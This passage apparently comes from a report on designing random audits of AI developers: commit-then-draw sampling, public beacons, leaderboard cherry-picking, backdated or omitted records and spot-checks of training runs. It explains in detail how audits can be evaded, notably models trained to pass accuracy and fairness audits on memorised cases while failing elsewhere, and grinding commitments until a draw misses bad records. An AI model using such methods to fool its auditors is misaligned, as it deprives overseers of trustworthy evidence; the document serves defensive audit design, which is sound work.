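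KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing a report, which leaves less time to exploit a leak, but a later draw would help more. If the PCAOB had selected audits with a beacon value published after KPMG had locked its files, PCAOB employees would have had no list to pass on. But it would have had to give up some of its freedom to pick audits that looked risky, or turn its risk criteria into a published selection rate for each group of audits.

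### Monitoring on a known schedule

A developer that faces repeated checks can also learn from the schedule. The EU's AI Act provides for continued monitoring of high-risk systems after release, and its Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to publish regular reports on content moderation. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a score in each of 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports. In one set of tests, the auditor checks four randomly chosen rounds.

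One simulated company knows which four of the twelve rounds the auditor will check. It reports honestly in those four and exaggerates its score by 5 percentage points in the other eight. The set-up guarantees that the auditor never catches it, because the company is honest in every round the auditor checks.

Burnat and Davidson then keep the same kind of random schedule but hide it from the company. In all 30 simulated runs, the auditor catches a company that exaggerates in every round, after an average of 1.3 rounds. The auditor also catches, in every run, a company that tries to guess the four scheduled rounds and reports honestly only in those, after an average of 2.1 rounds. This company escapes only if it guesses all four rounds correctly, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12.

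An auditor that checks more often after suspicious results does not solve the problem if the company knows the auditor's starting schedule. In the simulation, this auditor plans two checks and then checks every round once it sees a large enough gap. The informed company is honest in the two planned rounds, so the extra checks never begin, and it exaggerates in the other ten. If the auditor instead made four checks on a fixed schedule, the company could exaggerate in only eight rounds.

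The company can also exploit a predictable pass mark. The simulated auditor allows for chance variation, so it accepts larger gaps when a report is based on fewer cases. With 1,000 cases and a score around 50%, it flags any gap above about 3.1 points. With 100 cases, the margin grows to 9.8 points, and a 5-point exaggeration passes even in a round that the auditor checks. Requiring at least 500 cases exposes this tactic at the first check, but it also flags honest companies that have few cases to report.

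The benchmark tests a handful of fixed tactics on artificial data. Its companies have no profits or penalties to weigh, and its auditor knows the true score in every round it checks. Burnat and Davidson therefore make no claim about how often real companies behave this way. But their results show that a random schedule protects the audit only while the company does not know the schedule.

### Knowing the test data

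An audit of a model's behaviour may sample test cases instead of records or dates. Take the insurer that wants to prove its claims model accurate without revealing it, and suppose it saves money by denying claims. If it knows the test cases before it commits to a model, it can build one that decides those cases correctly and denies almost all other claims.

Luck and colleagues show that such a model can pass an audit even when all the cryptography works. The provider's zero-knowledge proof is valid because the model really does score well on the audit data. Requiring a second proof that the provider trained the model correctly doesn't help, because the deception is in the training data. The provider builds a training set in which the audit cases are labeled correctly and very similar cases are labeled incorrectly, and trains on it honestly, so the model learns to treat the audit cases as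 exceptions.

The main experiments use decision trees, which put each case through a series of simple questions to reach an answer. Luck and colleagues prove that if a tree keeps splitting the data until every final group contains only one answer, the method gives perfect accuracy on the audit data. Outside a small region around each audit case, the same tree always gives whatever single answer the provider wants.

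They tested the attack on six public datasets that researchers often use to study fairness:

- ACSEmployment, on employment in the United States
- Adult, on income
- COMPAS, on criminal reoffending
- German Credit and Default Credit, on lending
- Communities and Crime, on local crime rates

The audit set contained 1,000 cases, or 500 for the smaller German Credit dataset, and the researchers set aside 30% of the data to test each model on fresh cases. In the most striking result, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so this model was designed to give wrong answers on fresh data.

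Luck and colleagues also trained trees on the employment data to give the negative answer as often as possible, as an insurer might do with claims. On the audit data, the trees' accuracy approached 100%, and their share of negative answers stayed close to that of an honestly trained model. On fresh data, they gave the negative answer almost every time and were right in about 60% of cases.

The attack also works on fairness audits. In tests on three datasets, the researchers measured the gap between how often a model gives a favourable answer to men and to women. They could reliably train models that showed almost no gap on the audit data and nearly the largest possible gap on fresh data.

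Luck and colleagues report that the attacks on accuracy and fairness also work when the provider knows only a small part of the audit data. How much the provider gains depends on the pass mark. Suppose a model has to score 90%, and the provider knows half of the audit cases and gets all of those right. The model then needs only 80% on the rest. If the provider knows a tenth of the cases, the model needs about 89% on the rest, so a small leak doesn't allow a very inaccurate model to pass a strict audit.

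Luck and colleagues tried to detect forged training data by comparing it with the audit data, using two standard statistical tests. Welch's *t*-test compares the averages of two sets of numbers, and Levene's test compares how spread out they are. Neither test flagged any of the forged datasets at the usual 5% significance level. The provider had added many extra copies of the audit cases to its training data, which made the averages match almost perfectly. In one comparison of people's ages, Welch's statistic was 0.65 for honest data and 0.003 for forged data, where zero means identical averages. An auditor could treat such a close match as suspicious, but a provider could then add fewer copies, at a higher risk of failing the audit.

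#### How common the weakness is

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models with cryptography and found six of them at least partly vulnerable. Three of these measure accuracy, and their designers suggest using public datasets, which a provider could study before committing to its model. In the other three, the provider supplies the data that the certificate is based on.

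Of the three schemes that resist the attack, one makes the provider commit to its model and the customer commit to the test set before the customer reveals the tests. Both sides also pay a deposit, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy. The other two schemes check the model on customers' real queries during deployment. Luck and colleagues stress that the proofs in the six vulnerable schemes are technically correct but certify results on one dataset, while an auditor wants to know about future cases.

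The evidence is weaker for other kinds of model. A modified attack succeeded on three datasets against XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. For neural networks, Luck and colleagues give preliminary results but no proofs. On the employment data, their networks averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit cases and 69.8% on fresh ones, a gap of 19 points. They also tested the attack on artificial data, using networks with 226 million parameters in few but very large layers to encourage memorisation. None of the experiments involved a large language model, so they don't show how wide a gap a frontier developer could create.

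### Sampling after the commitment

Luck and colleagues propose a remedy they call commit-sample-prove, which follows the same order as commit, draw, open. The provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test cases, and the provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model does well enough on them.

Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 30% of all the cases it could face. If the provider has already fixed the model, each randomly drawn case has a 30% chance of exposing an error, and over thousands of cases the observed error rate will almost certainly be close to 30%. If the provider sees the cases first, it can choose a model that gets all of them right, and the observed rate is then not evidence of how the model performs on other cases. Requiring the provider to commit to a model before it sees the cases prevents it from making that choice.

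A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the precision. For *n* independent cases, the probability that the observed error rate differs from the true one by *δ* or more is at most

2exp(−2*nδ*²)

With 10,000 cases and *δ* = 0.02, this is 2exp(−8), or about 0.0007. Halving the margin to *δ* = 0.01 requires four times as many cases, or 40,000, to reach the same figure.

The auditor also has to allow for chance. Suppose it wants an error rate of at most 5%. If it required an observed rate of 5% or less, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would often fail. Luck and colleagues therefore add a margin, *δ*, to the pass mark. With 10,000 cases, *δ* is 2 percentage points, so the auditor passes any model with an observed error rate of up to 7%. A model with a true rate of 5% or less will then almost certainly pass, and one with a true rate above 9% will almost certainly fail. The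 certificate guarantees an accuracy of about 91%, rather than the intended 95%. With 40,000 cases, it guarantees about 93%.

Smaller samples give much weaker guarantees. For the same probability of error, the margin is about 6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 20 with 100. Opening 100 of 1,000 records can be a reasonable way to look for fraud, but 100 test cases are little help in telling whether a model is 90% or 95% accurate.

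Fairness audits need even more data, because their precision depends on the size of the smaller group being compared. If that group makes up 5% of cases, a sample of 10,000 contains only about 500 cases from it. To keep a margin of 0.02 with about a 0.1% probability of error, the auditor needs 10,000 cases from the smaller group, which means 200,000 in total unless the auditor deliberately samples more from that group.

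The guarantee covers only cases from the same source as the auditor's sample. If the auditor tests an insurance model on claims from one country, the guarantee doesn't cover claims from another. The provider usually learns the test cases during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for each audit.

Commit-sample-prove does not verify claims about how a provider handled private training data. For example, a provider may claim that it trained a model with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's record has much influence on the model. The amount of noise is set on the assumption that each person appears once in the data. If the provider copies someone's record many times, that person has far more influence than the noise can hide, but the provider can still truthfully prove that it followed the training procedure. Fresh test cases do not help,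 because the false assumption is about the training data, which the provider chose.

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate key, and the provider could prove that no key appears twice. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of forgery. AI developers may make similar claims, for example that they left certain data out of a training run. To check these claims, an auditor would need evidence about where the training data came from, which a random draw of test cases can't provide.

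### The case for predictable inspections

Some economic models favour regular or announced inspections over random ones. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator that can learn a firm's quality only through costly inspections, while the firm benefits from a reputation for quality. In their model, reviews on fixed dates are best if the regulator mainly wants information, but random inspections, with the same chance at every moment, are best if it mainly wants to motivate the firm to make an effort.

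An AI auditor often has both aims. A regulator may want up-to-date information about what a model can do, and a fixed schedule works for this if the developer has no reason to hide anything. If the developer would gain by making the model look safer than it is, the information is only as reliable as the developer's incentive to be honest, so the argument for random checks applies again.

A 2018 version of the work by Varas and colleagues describes a mixed policy. The regulator keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of firms it has not inspected for some time, and it inspects firms on the second list at random. A firm on the first list knows it is safe for a while, which seems to break the rule that the chance of inspection must stay above the threshold. The policy can still work if quality lasts, because a firm that lets its standards slip today may still have poor quality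 when it returns to the second list.

An auditor has to check at unpredictable times for violations that leave no lasting trace. If a developer switches off a safeguard for a weekend and leaves no record, an inspection in December will find nothing. When violations do leave lasting traces, the developer can know the date of the draw years in advance, provided it can't predict which records the auditor will draw. For example, if the developer commits to its test records every month, the auditor can draw from the whole year's records in December.

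*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that periodic inspections achieve the highest compliance in a model where a firm also reports its own lapses. This self-reporting resembles a duty to report safety incidents. The regulator suspends inspections while the firm admits that it is not complying. But the firm's efforts in the model affect only how soon its compliance is likely to change, and the change comes at a random time, so the firm can't break the rules all year and put everything right the day before a visit. An AI developer often could, for example by restoring a safety filter or finishing a backlog of paperwork.

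In some models of long projects, fixed inspection dates work best when the main task is to achieve a breakthrough, and random ones when it is to prevent a breakdown. Safety work at an AI developer is mostly about preventing breakdowns. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) also supports random timing. In its model, an employer can choose any monitoring technology, and the best one produces rare but informative signals at random times. When the employer wants the worker's effort to continue, a bad signal leads to immediate dismissal. A regulator could rarely impose such a severe penalty on an AI developer, so the exact design doesn't carry over.

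Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, makes a different argument for announcing where enforcement will take place. When police are plentiful or fines are high compared with the benefit of speeding, keeping police locations secret makes drivers obey the law everywhere. When enforcement is weak, announcing the locations at least makes them obey it there. The reasoning resembles that behind random crackdowns. Lazear also applies it to exams, where pupils who find learning hard learn more if they know what the exam will cover.

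If the deterrence threshold is 10%, an auditor that can repeat only five of a developer's 100 safety tests should announce which five, while one that can repeat 11 should keep its choice secret. The auditor might still announce that it will always repeat a few important tests, such as those for dangerous capabilities, and draw the rest at random.

Announcing a test helps only if preparing for it is useful in itself. A driver who slows down on one stretch of road makes that stretch safer, and a pupil who studies an announced chapter knows more about it. In the attack Luck and colleagues describe, the provider prepares by memorising 1,000 answers, and the model becomes no better at anything else. An auditor can therefore announce that it will test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, which gives the developer a reason to improve safeguards in that area. But the auditor should choose the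 individual questions only after the developer has committed to the model.

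## How can an audit mislead even when the draw is fair?

An honest beacon determines only which items in one commitment the auditor opens. The developer may have made this commitment after the draw, left bad records out of it, or made other commitments that nobody sees. It may also refuse to open the selected items.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose the developer commits to its 1,000 records five times. It reorders the records, uses new salts or adds a dummy record, so each version has a different hash. NoCherry feeds that hash into the draw, so each version gets an independent sample even if all five name the same drand round. Once drand publishes the value, the developer keeps a version whose sample contains no bad record and never mentions the others, which cryptographers call grinding.

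Under the rule for a choice among draws, five attempts reduce the detection probability from 0.653 to 0.653⁵, or about 0.12. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the developer escapes with probability 0.88 instead of 0.35. With fifty bad records, five attempts raise the chance of escape only from 0.0045 to 0.022. But a computer can prepare a commitment in a fraction of a second, and about 150 attempts would raise that chance to about one half.

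Grinding is easier still when a developer commits its records one at a time as they arise. At a sampling rate of 10%, each bad record has a 90% chance of not being selected. If the draw selects it, the developer registers it again with a new salt. Hiding ten bad records takes about eleven registrations on average.

Hidden attempts also undermine deterrence. If one record is bad and the audit samples 10% of records, the sanction must be at least 9 times the gain from the violation to deter it. Five hidden attempts lower the detection probability to 0.1⁵, which raises the minimum sanction to 99,999 times the gain. For a violation worth $1 million, the minimum rises from $9 million to about $100 billion.

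One extra draw can make cheating worthwhile. The developer that gains 10 from falsifying ten records and loses 9 if caught can expect to lose about 2.4 with one draw but gain about 1.9 with two.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

AI developers have had a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that scores and ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

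*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons. It found that companies could test several unreleased variants at once and publish a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision models. Google tested 10 between January and March, and The Decoder reports that Amazon tested 7.

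The two sides disagree about how much this helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty variants in another. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that the gain disappears as new users vote.

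Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replies, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary chance. But a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this kind of chance. LMArena's point about new votes is stronger, because votes cast after a model's release are a fresh sample that the company could not select.

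Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. This gap is harder to interpret because one variant may really have been better. LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. A developer that commits to the same records five times can't defend itself this way, because the records are equally bad each time.

They also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues believe only some companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena answers that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It adds that it helped Cohere, an AI company that employs many of the researchers, test nine unreleased models in early 2025. The researchers disclose that they have submitted Cohere's models to the leaderboard.

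The Llama 4 case also involved a substitution. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the model on its leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. According to The Decoder, the ordinary version scored much worse. If Meta had published a commitment to the model it tested, anyone could have compared it with the model Meta released.

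The site has since changed some of its rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), companies may openly test several variants, and a score based on pre-release votes stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added that nobody can stop a public model's test once it has begun. A company that offers early access to a model on the site must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

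Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and receives the results privately. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many variants a company tried before it published a score.

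### One commitment for each audit

Arena at least sees every attempt, because all the tests run on its own site, but a developer in an audit can send its commitments to servers that do not communicate with one another. NoCherry therefore allows only one commitment under each name. Each name consists of the developer's public key, a title such as "safety tests" and a number. The relying party decides in advance on the name and the list of servers it requires. Each server registers the first commitment it receives under a name and refuses any others.

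Suppose the relying party requires receipts from servers A, B and C, and only C is honest. A and B may sign receipts for all five of the developer's commitments, but C signs a receipt for only one, so only that commitment can have all three receipts. If all three servers are honest and the developer sends different commitments to A and B, neither commitment can have all three receipts.

The developer still learns its sample before the relying party does, because anyone who has the commitment can compute the selection as soon as the beacon value is public. If the sample contains a bad record, the developer can discard its receipts, claim that server B never answered, and ask to start again under a new name. This excuse is plausible because some honest submissions failed in the tests.

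The relying party therefore has to ask the servers directly:

- After the draw, it requests a signed list of the commitments that each server holds under the developer's key and title, and a copy of any with the agreed number.
- If a copy carries the developer's signature, that commitment is the audit. The developer fails unless it supplies all the receipts and openings for it.
- If the servers hold two different signed commitments under the same name, the developer also fails.
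- The relying party accepts a new name only if every server answers and none lists the old one. A silent server could be the only honest one, with the abandoned commitment in its files.

A dishonest server cannot use this procedure to frame a developer, because an entry without the developer's signature does not count. But the relying party has to ask before the servers delete their copies.

Even an honest developer's audit fails if one server breaks down after the others have registered the commitment, and the developer cannot simply retry. Karamuk and colleagues suggest using a later beacon round to give every server more time to respond. An annual audit could easily wait an hour instead of a few seconds.

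#### Free identities

None of this works if the developer can take on a new identity for each attempt. Anyone can create a signing key for free, so if the relying party accepts any key, the developer can register five commitments under five keys, and every server will correctly report one commitment per key. A server can confirm that a key belongs to a public identifier, but this does not help if identifiers are also free.

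The limit on identities has to come from outside the protocol. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry in a shared benchmark for video models, where each institution joins by invitation and runs one node under one accountable identity. For audits of AI companies, a regulator could keep a register with one key per company.

The name also has to refer to the records under audit, whoever the auditor is. Otherwise a developer could hire three auditors to examine the same records, each using a different name for the audit and a fair draw, and publish only the most favourable report.

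### Backdated commitments

The name rule does not ensure that the developer made its one commitment before the draw. The developer could wait for the beacon value, then try different salts until it finds a version whose sample contains no bad record. The round number in the document doesn't show when the developer wrote it, because the beacon's schedule is public. The audit can rule out this attack only by assuming that at least one required server reports the time honestly, and Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is close to the property they would like to prove.

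Backdating has happened in web security. Browsers rely on certificate authorities, companies that sign certificates confirming which key belongs to which website. Browser makers had decided to block any certificate issued after 1 January 2016 that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* describes how an authority called WoSign backdated certificates to December 2015 to get around the deadline. According to the PKI Consortium (2016), WoSign first denied the allegations, then admitted to backdating 64 certificates after Mozilla found forensic evidence.

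Mozilla had cryptographic proof for only three of the certificates, which contained receipts signed by independent public logs and dated after 1 January 2016. For the rest, it had to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as changes in the templates that WoSign used. Ristic (2017) points out that nobody can verify a certificate's dates unless public logs are in wide use.

Google (2016) stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign. For a time, it still trusted older ones that met its policy on public logs or belonged to a limited set of known customers. Mozilla (2016) also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong.

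A public transparency log makes commitments harder to backdate. Its operator keeps all entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the root. Outsiders save each root and check that the new tree extends the old one without changing it. If the operator inserted a backdated commitment into an old tree, the tree's root would no longer match the one outsiders had saved. The operator could still show different roots to different people, but they would discover this if they compared roots. A log also lets a relying party see every commitment under a given key, but not which keys belong to the same company.

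NoCherry does not include such a log, and Karamuk and colleagues leave it to future work. They also consider having the developer sign the value of the anchor round instead of only its number. This would prove that the developer signed after that round, but an audit needs proof that it signed before the draw. An outside timestamping service could provide that proof.

A slower schedule would help too. If the developer publishes its commitment on Monday and the rule uses a beacon value from Friday, journalists, regulators and competitors have four days to save a copy. Small errors in a server's clock would then not matter.

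### Records missing from the list

A developer can mislead the audit more simply by leaving out the ten bad records. It commits to the other 990 on time and under the right name, then opens every record the draw selects. The auditor would find no bad records even if it checked all 990, and the commitment cannot prove that the developer listed every record.

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to sample from a source that includes them. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor can sample shipping documents and check that each shipment appears in the accounts. To look for unrecorded debts, the auditor can sample later payments and trace what each one was for.

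Election auditors also check the list separately. They draw ballots from a manifest, which states how many ballots each container holds. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, Bañuelos and Stark (2012) explain that a compliance audit must first establish that the paper trail is accurate enough. They call the sampling audit "mere theater" if there is no strong evidence of this.

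Bañuelos and Stark's method deals with errors in the manifest. Officials work out an upper limit on the number of ballots, for instance by counting voters' signatures in the poll books, and draw from that number instead of the manifest's total. If the draw selects a ballot they cannot find, they assume it showed whatever would count most strongly against the reported result. Bañuelos and Stark prove that this makes the audit at least as strict as it would have been with an accurate manifest. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting at remote locations, uses the method for paper ballots delayed or lost in the mail.

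The same idea can remove the advantage of leaving records out. Suppose the auditor knows from an independent source that the developer ran 1,000 tests, but the developer lists only 990. The auditor draws 100 numbers from 1 to 1,000, ten of which have no record. The chance of drawing at least one of those ten is 65%, the same as the chance of drawing a bad record if the developer had included them all. If the count is exact, the auditor can also ask for the missing ten.

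An upper limit on the number of records is less useful here than in an election, where the audit can make up for a few missing records by examining more ballots. If the auditor knows only that there were at most 1,050 tests, and an honest developer lists all 1,000 that it ran, more than 99% of samples will include a number without a record. If a single bad record means failure, almost every honest developer would then fail.

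#### Establishing a complete list

Sequence numbers are the easiest way to make omissions visible. The developer's testing software can number each test as the test starts and immediately commit to the number and a description of the test. Deleting a test later leaves a gap in the sequence, and the developer cannot wait for the result before deciding whether to list the test. But a test that an engineer runs outside the software gets no number, so omitting it leaves no gap.

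Independent counts can reveal some of those tests. A cloud provider's bills show how much computing the developer bought, and an inventory of the developer's own chips allows a similar estimate. If the committed records account for only 9,000 of 10,000 hours of chip time, the developer has to explain the rest. As with the shipping documents, the auditor can also draw 100 jobs from the provider's logs and look for the matching records. A hosting company could count the requests that reach a deployed model. Counts reveal large omissions better than small ones, because a test that uses a thousandth of a month's computing can be smaller than the measurement error.

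Interviews can uncover work that left little trace in the bills. An auditor can choose employees at random, ask which tests they ran in the past month and look for those tests in the committed list. Employees may forget, lie or fear for their jobs, so interviews that reveal no omissions are weak evidence that the list is complete. If an employee remembers a specific test that is missing from the list, that is much stronger evidence of a problem.

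A developer that knows the auditor expects 1,000 entries could fill the ten gaps with random strings. The auditor cannot tell these from real commitments until the draw selects one and the developer cannot open it.

### Records that the developer does not open

Karamuk and colleagues' rule that a selected record without an opening counts as a failure has precedents in financial auditing. When auditors test whether a company followed its own procedures, the PCAOB says they should ordinarily treat an item they cannot examine as a departure from those procedures. When they test amounts of money, they consider looking for other evidence if errors in the missing items would change their conclusion. They must also consider what the missing documents imply about management's honesty. The Australian AUASB standard has a similar rule and lets auditors replace a selected item only when the planned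 check does not apply to it.

Even a little leniency would help a cheating developer considerably. A sample of 100 contains on average only one of the ten bad records, so the developer usually has to hide very few records. If the auditor excused one missing file per sample as ordinary untidiness, the developer's chance of passing would rise from 35% to about 74%.

Under the strict rule, an honest developer that carelessly loses ten of its 1,000 files also has a 65% chance of failing, so it needs reliable backups. It may also hold records that it cannot legally show, such as ones containing another company's confidential data. It has to declare these before the draw, because a developer that objects afterwards may be doing so only because of which records were drawn. The auditor then has to check the reason for every exemption, since a dishonest developer would try to exempt its ten bad records.

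## How can training runs and deployed models be spot-checked?

A model is made up of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in a long series of small steps. At each step, the developer's software uses a batch of data to calculate how every weight should change, then updates the weights. The next step starts from the updated weights. An auditor who has the code, the data and the weights from the start of a step can repeat it and check whether it produces the same weights.

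A training run is therefore a population that an auditor can sample. The usual scheme works as follows:

1. The developer commits to its code, its training data and the starting weights.
2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and other working values, and commits to each one.
3. A later draw selects some of the segments between checkpoints.
4. The developer opens the checkpoints at both ends of each selected segment. The auditor reruns the segment from the first and compares its result with the second.

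If a training run has 1,000 segments and the developer added undeclared data to ten of them, an auditor who reruns 100 segments chosen at random has a 65% chance of catching at least one of the ten. This takes about a tenth of the computing power used for training.

Each checkpoint ends one segment and begins the next, so if the final model did not come from the declared training, at least one segment, and possibly only one, will fail to reproduce. A developer could train honestly for 999 segments and swap in different weights during the last, and an auditor who reran a random 10% of the segments would catch this only 10% of the time. An auditor with access to all the checkpoints can measure how far the weights moved in every segment without rerunning any, and always rerun the segments with the largest changes in addition to those drawn at random.

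### Early proposals

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking chips as well as training records, so that governments could enforce rules on large training runs, including rules agreed between countries. Firmware on specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Inspectors would sample chips and ask the developer to prove which training run had produced each snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unregistered stock.

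Sampling chips can expose an undeclared training run. If a developer owns 10,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a run, a random sample of 30 chips has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. The developer would have no valid record to explain that chip's snapshot. This assumes that the firmware saved a snapshot during the secret run and that the developer could not tamper with it. Systems that sample only segments cannot find such a run, because it has no commitments.

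Proof-of-learning, published in 2021 by Jia and colleagues, used checkpoints much as the scheme above does. The verifier accepted a segment if its own weights came close enough to the developer's. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that other researchers later forged such proofs by exploiting this tolerance.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced proof-of-training-data and looked for a test that requires less computation. A model does unusually well on examples for a while after training on them. A verifier can test each checkpoint on the data the developer claims to have used most recently and look for this temporary effect.

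The effect is evidence that the model saw the declared data, but it does not rule out that it also saw other data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the test could not reliably detect added data. *OVIG* reports that an attacker secretly pushing a model towards wrong answers changed 86% of the answers it targeted when this test was the only constraint.

### Where the draw comes from

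*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses public randomness to fix the order of the training data. Its system, ZkAudit, produces zero-knowledge proofs covering every training step, so it does not need to sample steps. The order still matters because a developer can change how a model behaves on particular inputs just by rearranging the training examples. To prevent this, the developer commits to each example and publishes the commitments sorted by value, so it cannot choose the order of the list. Timestamped public random bits then determine the order in which training uses the examples.

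An appendix describes an alternative that needs no public source of randomness. The developer hashes the commitments into a Merkle root and uses the root as its random bits. The security argument assumes that the hash behaves like a random function, so the developer cannot choose the output of any one attempt. But it can make many attempts by changing one salt, computing the new root and checking the resulting order. If it wants two particular examples out of 1,000 to come last, about one order in 500,000 puts them there, and a computer can try that many within minutes. Public random bits prevent this if they are released after the developer has made its commitments.

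*OVIG* also takes its randomness from an outside source, either a block hash or a beacon value that appears after the provider has posted its commitments. The provider cannot compute the audit seed until it has committed to one version of its records, so it gains nothing by trying different versions in private. A beacon such as drand is safer than a block hash, which miners can manipulate.

The developer has to store everything the random draw might select until the draw takes place. *OVIG* estimates the storage needed for a run that trains 24.9 million weights over a million steps. Saving the weights after every step would take 90.6 tebibytes, while saving them every 2,000 steps would take 46.5 gibibytes.

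#### Challenges derived from the developer's own record

Liu and Sharma avoid most of this storage by making a separate draw as soon as each step ends. The software records a hash of the data and fingerprints of the model's state before and after the update. It then hashes this record with the earlier chain of records and a nonce (a number used once), and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, software on the developer's own machine reruns the step and compares the results. Otherwise, it discards the old state. Every record goes into a signed chain, which an outside verifier can check without repeating any training.

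This keeps the order of commit, draw and open within each step, but the draw comes from the developer's own record. If the developer could compute the challenge in private, the check would be worthless. The developer could prepare a bad step, compute its challenge and, in the 1% of cases where the challenge triggered a rerun, change something trivial, such as the last digit of one weight, and try again. Hiding 1,000 bad steps would take about 1,010 attempts. Without these retries, the chance that all 1,000 would escape a rerun is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

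Liu and Sharma try to prevent such retries in two ways. A small program called the attestor computes the hash with a secret key and replaces the key after each use. The developer therefore has to submit a step to learn whether that step will be checked, and cannot ask again about a slightly different version. The verifier also accepts only one attempt for each nonce and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

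The first protection works only if the developer cannot read or modify a program that runs on its own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise the attestor's code and describe its security as an "engineering assumption". Their threat model gives the developer control of the training script, memory and storage, so this is a strong assumption to make about a large AI company with skilled engineers.

For their formal proofs, they instead assume that the attestor runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves to outsiders that a program ran correctly. Whoever operates such a machine can normally see the program's secrets, so it would stop the developer from forging a result but not from trying out steps in private.

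The second protection depends on who issues the nonces. A developer that can discard a run and start another under a new nonce faces the same temptation as one that makes repeated commitments. Liu and Sharma argue that retries are impractical because, at a 1% checking rate, the developer would need about 100 complete training runs on average. That figure is far too high for a small violation. A single bad step escapes detection at least 99% of the time, so one run is usually enough. The developer would need an average of 100 runs only if there were about 458 bad steps, since 0.99⁴⁵⁸ is about 0.01.

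Using an outside source of randomness to choose which steps to check would remove the need for a secret key. In the public version of the system, the developer already streams its records to a verifier's website, which could log when each record arrives and use the next drand value to decide whether to check that step. With three seconds between drand values and a tenth of a second per step, the developer would have to keep up to about 30 steps' worth of material until the next value appears.

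It could save one complete copy of the model and replay forward from it, instead of saving 30. Liu and Sharma analyse this method for a different purpose, to reduce the overhead of copying data out of the chip. With a 1% checking rate, and if saving a copy adds as much overhead as replaying one step, their formula gives an optimum of one copy about every 14 steps.

### When honest machines disagree

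An auditor who reruns a segment correctly may still get weights that differ from an honest developer's, because computers round numbers as they add, and the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

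Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most training, split large sums into thousands of parallel calculations. Different GPU models split them differently, so they round at different points. Srivastava and colleagues found that the weights from runs on different GPU models drifted further apart as training went on, even with the same software, data order and random seed.

These differences are a problem for any audit based on hashes, because even a tiny difference changes the hash. If the auditor instead accepts results that are merely close, a dishonest developer can hide a deviation within the tolerance.

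#### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues make the developer's and auditor's machines agree exactly. Both machines calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the result of each operation to 32 bits. This removes most small differences but fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two rounded numbers. If the machines round to two decimal places, for example, the developer's 2.34501 becomes 2.35 and the auditor's 2.34499 becomes 2.34. The developer therefore logs that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

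The auditor must not copy every rounding decision. Suppose both parties round to two decimal places, and the developer has 2.34001 while the auditor has 2.33999. Both should end at 2.34, which means the developer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. If the auditor copied "down", it would get 2.33. The developer therefore logs "ignore" in such cases.

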